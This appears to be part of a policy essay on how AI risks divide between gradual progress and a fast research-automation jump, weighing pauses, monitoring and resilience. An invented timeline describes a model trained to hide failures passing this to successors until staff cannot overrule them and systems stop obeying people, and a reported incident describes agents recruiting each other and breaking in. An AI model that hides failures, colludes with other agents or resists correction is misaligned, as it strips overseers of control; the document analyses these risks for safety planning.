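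*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. A president or chief executive could use AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Better alignment would not prevent this, because a perfectly obedient system would carry out the coup. Suppose that, once AI is powerful enough to take over a country, there is a 20 per cent chance that misaligned systems do so. If they don't, there is a 10 per cent chance that a small group uses AI to seize power, or 8 per cent overall. If better alignment research cut the first risk to 5 per cent, the second would rise to 9.5 per cent and become the larger risk. So misalignment may be the larger risk in the fast phase only while it remains unsolved.

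Diffusion gives more people the means to misuse AI, but Chan and colleagues suggest that it could also help preserve checks on power, because rivals, courts and citizens would have capable systems too. If capabilities stopped spreading during a jump, the risk of misuse by outsiders would fall but the risk of insiders abusing power would rise, so the total risk from people using AI to do harm might be no lower.

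### Three ways to date a risk

Some risks cross the boundary between the phases because their effects come long after their causes. One can date such a risk by its cause, by the first visible harm, or by the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. These are seconds apart in a car crash, but they could be months or years apart when a misaligned model corrupts its successors, as in this invented timeline.

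| Month | Event | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A company trains model A, and its grading accidentally rewards hiding failures | Gradual |
| 8 | Model A takes over most of the company's research | Jump begins |
| 10 | Model A prepares training data for model B, which learns to hide failures too | Fast |
| 12 | Model B's successors run the company's security and safety tests, and staff can no longer overrule them | Fast |
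| 18 | Progress levels off as the company runs short of chips | Jump ends |
| 24 | The systems openly stop obeying people | After the jump |

The cause dates from month 0, in the gradual phase. The point of no return is month 12, in the fast phase, and the first visible harm comes in month 24, after the fast phase has ended. This is therefore a risk of the fast phase only if it is dated by its point of no return.

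The Hugging Face incident was a small version of the same sequence, without a point of no return. In a training run on 12 May, an agent left the first message asking other agents for help. An OpenAI team saw signs of such activity in late May, but the people who later responded to the security problem didn't realise how important those signs were. The break-in came in July, about two months after the first message, and OpenAI could still isolate the research model's weights and halt its training runs. If AI progress had been ten times faster, those two months would have brought 20 months' worth of progress at the normal pace, and the company might have been using several later models by the time it investigated.

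Each way of dating a risk has practical problems. Causes can be hard to identify even afterwards. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. There may be no single point of no return, because the chance of putting things right could fall from 90 to 10 per cent over several weeks. Visible harm is the easiest to date but the least useful as a warning, since it may come too late for anyone to act.

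Misuse and structural harm can also carry over from one phase to the next. If a spy steals a model's weights a month before the jump, the theft happens in the gradual phase but most of the damage occurs in the fast one. A government might automate its police while progress is slow, then use them to keep power it gained during the jump.

Fear of a jump in the fast phase can cause harm earlier, in the gradual phase, if it leads to a war to stop a rival from pulling ahead. Such a war could break out even if the jump never happens.

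### The order of risks in one system's life

Over the life of a single AI system, the risks come in a different order. Misalignment comes first, because the system may acquire the wrong aims in training. Once its developer releases it, people can misuse it. As it spreads through the economy, institutions come to depend on it and structural risks appear. Competition makes each stage more dangerous.

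This is compatible with the claim that misuse and structural risk come before misalignment, because that claim covers the whole course of AI development, while the order described here repeats with every new model. A model from 2024 could have acquired bad aims in training and still have been too weak to do much with them, while a person could already use it for fraud. Misalignment can therefore arise first in each model even if it is the last of the three risks to become serious.

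The balance of risk would change during a jump partly because a single system's life could be much shorter. In the gradual phase, developers release most of their models, so most models go through all the stages and many generations are in use at once. In the fast phase, a company might train a model, use it for research for a few weeks and replace it without selling it. Few outsiders could misuse that model, and the economy would have no time to depend on it. The company's staff could still misuse it, and the model's training could still have gone wrong.

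The simple order has exceptions too. A developer may use a model inside the company before training has finished, and the trouble in July 2026 started during such use. Misalignment can also develop after training. In the Hugging Face incident, agents picked up goals from one another while they worked.

### A weaker version of the division

Risks still divide between the two phases, though less cleanly, if each is dated by when its harm becomes irreversible. While people still do most AI research, misaligned systems can do real harm, but people can usually shut them down. An irreversible catastrophe in this phase is more likely to come from misuse, or from slow structural damage if the phase lasts for decades. Once AI does most of the research, the risk from misalignment probably grows fastest, because systems may become able to resist correction. Misuse and structural risk remain, but the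 people best placed to do irreversible harm are now the few who control the leading systems or have stolen them. Misalignment may not be the largest risk in the fast phase, and the flaw that causes a takeover could date from years before that phase begins.

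## What the division means for priorities

The order in which dangers arrive is a poor guide to where effort will do the most good. Humanity has to survive the gradual phase before it can face the fast one. But even if misuse and structural harm are the most likely causes of an irreversible catastrophe while progress is gradual, and the risk from misalignment grows fastest during a jump, it doesn't follow that people should work on misuse and structural harm first.

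### Two dangers in sequence

Let p₁ be the chance of an irreversible catastrophe in the gradual phase, and p₂ the chance of one in the fast phase if humanity gets that far. The total risk is

p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

The total risk across the two phases is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. Swapping the two risks would leave this total unchanged, so a danger isn't more important just because it comes first.

Suppose, for illustration, that p₁ is 5 per cent and p₂ is 30 per cent. The total risk is then 33.5 per cent. Cutting the early risk by a tenth, to 4.5 per cent, lowers the total by 0.35 percentage points. (The drop is less than half a point because a later catastrophe still happens in 30 per cent of the cases where the early one is averted.) Cutting the later risk by a tenth, to 27 per cent, lowers the total by 2.85 points. Work on the early risk would have to be about eight times as tractable to do as much good,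 meaning that the same effort would have to remove about eight times as large a share of the early risk as it would of the later risk.

Early work can reduce the later risk too. Protecting models from theft now may also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself out later, and fixing a flaw in today's models may stop their successors from inheriting it. Suppose work that removes a tenth of the early risk also removes 2 per cent of the later risk, taking it from 30 to 29.4 per cent. The reduction in later risk alone lowers the total by 0.57 percentage points, more than the reduction in early risk does.

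Side effects can also be harmful. If a government reduced misuse by restricting the best models to a few trusted organisations, one of them might find it easier to seize power during a jump. With these numbers, a rise in the later risk from 30 to 30.4 per cent would cancel the whole benefit of cutting the early risk by a tenth.

The table shows how many percentage points total risk falls when the same effort goes to early or later work. Each row below the first changes one of the first row's assumptions.

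| Assumption | Early work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort removes a tenth of either risk | 0.35 | 2.85 |
| Early work also removes 2% of the later risk | 0.92 | 2.85 |
| Early work also removes 10% of the later risk | 3.22 | 2.85 |
| A jump has only a 25% chance, and a long gradual phase without one carries a 15% risk | 1.21 | 0.71 |
| Later work already gets ten times as much money | 0.35 | 0.29 |
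| AI systems would eventually have done 90% of the later work anyway | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The fourth row matters because early work helps whether or not a jump comes, while work on the fast phase may help only if one does. A gradual phase that lasts for decades also gives misuse and structural harm more time to cause a catastrophe. With these figures, early work is more valuable if the chance of a jump is below 37.5 per cent.

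The fifth row is about neglectedness. If each doubling of spending removes the same share of a risk, an extra million dollars does ten times as much for a problem that gets $100 million a year as for one that gets $1 billion. Neglectedness is easier to judge for particular projects than for whole phases. For instance, companies already pay to protect their own computers, but they have little reason to pay for a vaccine factory that may never be used.

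Lead times further complicate the choice, because longer projects have to start earlier and are less likely to finish before the jump. If there were a 40 per cent chance of a jump within two years and a 60 per cent chance within five, a two-year project started now would have a 60 per cent chance of being finished before the jump, while a vaccine factory that took five years to build would have only a 40 per cent chance. Forecasts of the jump range from 2027 to the 2040s or later, so people who agree about every risk could still disagree about whether to start building.

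The formula also leaves out every disaster that humanity could recover from. A pandemic that killed 100 million people might be one of these, but preventing it would be a very good reason to work on misuse.

### What MIT's expert survey measured

The 5 and 30 per cent are invented, and the most detailed recent survey of AI risks can't supply real figures to replace them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, run in late 2025 for a project at MIT. The experts answered in three rounds, read each other's reasons between rounds and could change their answers. For each of 24 risks, they estimated how likely various levels of harm were by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

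If organisations took no new measures against AI risk, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, with a 21.5 per cent and 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe respectively. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

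These answers can't be divided between the two phases. The survey asked about one five-year period and didn't ask whether the harm would come before or after AI took over AI research. The categories don't match the usual sources of risk either, because Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities to include harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an online tool for exploring the results, sorts them by type of risk, not by phase.

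The probabilities also look high. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the experts may not have believed the combined chance was that high, but people often overestimate small probabilities when they consider a long list one item at a time. The threshold of a million deaths is also low. Grey and Segerie define a catastrophe as affecting about 800 times as many people.

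The survey is more useful as evidence that experts think ordinary precautions would help with most risks but leave some of the worst ones high. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, argues that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

### Problems that can wait for aligned superintelligence

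The last row of the earlier table depends on how much of today's work AI systems will make redundant. Some people take this idea much further and argue that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so no other problem would matter, and that an aligned one could solve the other problems better than people can.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this argument for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery dramatically faster, searching for new drugs without it will make a difference only until then. But they think people should start early on a problem if it will arrive before superintelligence can help, if the chance to solve it will disappear, or if early work would improve the help AI eventually gives.

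MacAskill and Moorhouse's most important example of a problem that could arrive too soon is a small group of people using AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. A more capable system couldn't easily restore the balance of power later, because the group would control that system too. They expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, since it is easier for AI to take over with the help of people who already have some power. If they're right, the first great danger of the fast phase could be people misusing AI.

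The chance to solve a problem can disappear because early decisions shape later ones or because a solution takes too long. For example, states are now settling norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and voters may have to wait years to replace a leader. AI could help draft a treaty faster, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up the politics.

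Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have no such reason to share. This opportunity may already be shrinking, because American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, and a country that expects to win will demand a larger share. Each side would also have to trust the other to keep its promise when nobody could enforce it.

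Early work can also change who gets help from AI and how good that help is. Officials in sensitive parts of the American and British governments can't easily use the best publicly available models. If governments waited for a jump before approving secure versions, officials might lack them during its most important months. Developers can also decide in advance what a model should do in a crisis, such as when a president orders it to act in a way that may be unconstitutional.

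MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for technologies that will probably come late, such as nanotechnology, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in them.

These tests often divide a single problem into parts. People can leave much of the search for better vaccines to AI, but they have to build the factories beforehand. They can't wait for an aligned superintelligence to solve alignment, because somebody has to align it first. But developers can leave some alignment research to weaker AI systems, as long as they have good reason to trust the results.

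### When slowing down helps

A pause gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people also have to live with existing systems for longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare these effects. In the main scenario, if nobody slows down, AI goes from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in 18 months, and there is a 75 per cent chance that humanity permanently loses control.

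The danger in the model has two parts. Operating a system adds some risk every month, and training a more capable one adds risk with each advance, however quickly or slowly it comes. Safety research reduces both kinds of risk for every later system. The benefit of pausing for one month is roughly

v = mA − w

where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is all the danger still ahead, and w is the danger from operating the current system during that month. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

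At the start of takeoff, A is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a one-month pause reduces the hazard by about 0.117. A one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. But by month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already very dangerous and little danger remains ahead for new research to prevent. If safety research achieved nothing, m would be zero and a pause would add risk at any time.

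Both the 75 and the 40 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value of m that makes a year's pause produce the 40 per cent, so this isn't independent evidence that a pause would work. The model is more useful for working out what else would have to be true.

For example, a regulator might want to promise both a low monthly risk and a short delay. Gan considers a risk limit of about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and a maximum delay of one year. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all the available computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, including the extra year. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as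 productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any plan.

In one plan that comes fairly close to that limit, a company spends a year doing only safety research and then develops AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during the year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety research. This works as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value that AI services would have given them over five years.

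Gan's model counts only the risk from misalignment, and adding misuse could change the answer. If outsiders had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month until takeoff ends, a year's pause would add about 2.4 percentage points of misuse risk. That is small compared with a fall in misalignment risk from 75 to 40 per cent. But Gan notes that AI researchers give much lower estimates in surveys, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If developing AI at full speed carried a 5 per cent risk, and safety research were just as productive, the same pause would reduce that risk to about 1.9 per cent. The added misuse risk would cancel about three-quarters of that gain, unless people used the year to improve their defences.

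### Slowing down with rivals

A company or country that slows down alone may achieve much less than one that slows down together with its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan compares three companies racing for commercial leadership with the same three under a common limit on research. The racing companies finish takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the limit that is best for them jointly, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 per cent.

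Each company races anyway because speeding up improves its own chance of winning, while the others share the added danger. If one company alone slows to the joint pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so total risk falls much less than if they all slowed to that pace. The exact difference between 18 and 69 months deserves little weight, because Gan chose the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed.

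The model is still useful for judging what kind of rule might help. In late September 2026, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the companies would keep racing. In the same model, requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would help more but still leave a 54 per cent chance of catastrophe.

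Countries face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a rival country that is six months behind and initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the rival loses that source and needs 12 months to catch up. This gives the leader some room to pause, but a badly timed slowdown can make the world less safe. Two of the rules Gan tests (a monthly risk limit and a requirement to do AI research with older models) reduce the leader's risk but raise the global risk. They slow the leader late in takeoff, when the rival can catch up and have a very capable and dangerous system of its own.

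The two countries could agree to pause together and monitor each other. But if they kept adding chips, then the longer the pause lasted, the less time a country that secretly broke the agreement would need to reach the frontier. In the example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. The other country would have less time to respond, so it would need more intensive monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

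The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. By Gan's numbers, cheaper monitoring would be enough on its own only if it cut costs by much more than half. The countries might also have to limit the growth in chips, because that growth shortens the warning.

### Time before and during takeoff

Some people argue instead that developing AI quickly now is safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many people at the company thought the safest combination was a short wait followed by a slow takeoff. Part of the argument is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, so it can make sense to give up some time before takeoff to make takeoff longer.

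Time during takeoff is valuable for several reasons. Researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and may find problems that weaker ones don't have. Governments often pass laws only after seeing a danger, and people learn to deal with AI partly by using it. If the need for safety work peaks some way into the fast phase, as Cotton-Barratt expects, extra months just before the peak could be especially valuable.

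Whether speeding up AI now would slow it down later depends on how companies speed it up. If they reach an Automated Coder sooner through better algorithms, they'll have fewer chips at that point, so automated research will begin more slowly. In Gan's model, if better algorithms start takeoff a year early, it begins with a quarter of the computing power and lasts about 27 months instead of 18. The world loses 12 months before takeoff and gains almost nine during it, which is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is at least 1.4 times as valuable as a month before.

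If companies go faster by buying chips sooner, the trade is much worse. Takeoff starts a year early with the same number of chips as it would have had otherwise and still lasts 18 months, so the world loses a year and gets nothing in return. Early products may have this effect, because developers can spend the revenue on chips.

Nor is it clear that a month of safety research is worth more later. Early research can protect every system that comes after it. Gan tests when a company should take a one-year pause for safety research during takeoff:

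| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Safety knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 |

Waiting a long time to pause makes sense only in the last case, where more capable AI makes safety research much more productive and old findings stop applying to new systems. Even then, waiting until month 9.2 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 27 per cent, only slightly better than the 30 per cent from pausing immediately. The company also has to recognise the right moment, and a pause that starts too late can add risk.

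So the claim is probably true for experiments that need very capable AI, but false for much of the other work. Nine more months during takeoff would be little help to a government that needed three years to build a vaccine factory or negotiate a treaty, so for that work a year before takeoff is worth more.

### Preparation, pauses and resilience

The main recommendations from autumn 2026 differ partly because they rest on different forecasts. Chan and colleagues are uncertain whether a jump will come and want governments to prepare measures now, then activate them as the evidence changes. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so the proposal has some support inside the companies it would regulate.

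Governments would start by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving. Independent evaluators could test new systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Governments would also develop ways to pause particular research projects in data centres and to check that other countries were keeping to agreements, and they would rehearse their response to a jump. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

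The plan depends on recognising when to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because otherwise each advance may look too small to justify action. But whether the trigger has been reached could depend on how AI's share of the work is measured. In August 2026, Anthropic was well short of a trigger set at half if only work that Claude led counts, but well past it if work on which Claude collaborated also counts.

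Lifland and colleagues think it is too late to wait for a clearer signal. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and call for an immediate pause or substantial slowdown, ideally industry-wide and followed by an international agreement. One reason is that companies are not on track to align such a system, and using a misaligned one to improve AI would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

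Gan's model gives this proposal some support, because pausing early adds little danger and leaves more time for safety research to protect later systems. But an early pause is also more likely to be unnecessary. If AI research was never going to cause a jump, people would have given up a year of better medicines and other benefits for much less safety than the model predicts. A pause by American companies alone would also give their rivals time to catch up, so the proposal depends on its call for an industry-wide pause and an agreement.

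Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by the technology itself. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as independent agents.

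Critical infrastructure is an obvious place to start. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against the risks. A power company that can run its grid by hand for a week is better placed to survive a criminal's cyberattack, an accidental error by an AI system or an attack by a misaligned agent, and it doesn't need to predict which will happen.

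Resilience is therefore a good example of early work that also reduces later risk. It would be much less useful against a strongly superhuman system that had time to plan around a city's backup generators, so it can't replace alignment if a jump is likely. But it would still be useful if a jump never came, unlike much of the work on controlling superintelligence.

People who agree on the size of every danger could still choose differently between these proposals if they disagree about how likely a jump is. With the illustrative figures from the two-phase model, someone who gives a jump a 20 per cent chance should put early risks first, while someone who gives it a 60 per cent chance should put the fast phase first. A government that can't tell which estimate is right has a strong reason to begin with reporting rules, better security for AI models and backup systems for essential services,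 because these would help in either case. It also has reason to negotiate the terms of a pause now, since it may not have time after a jump begins.
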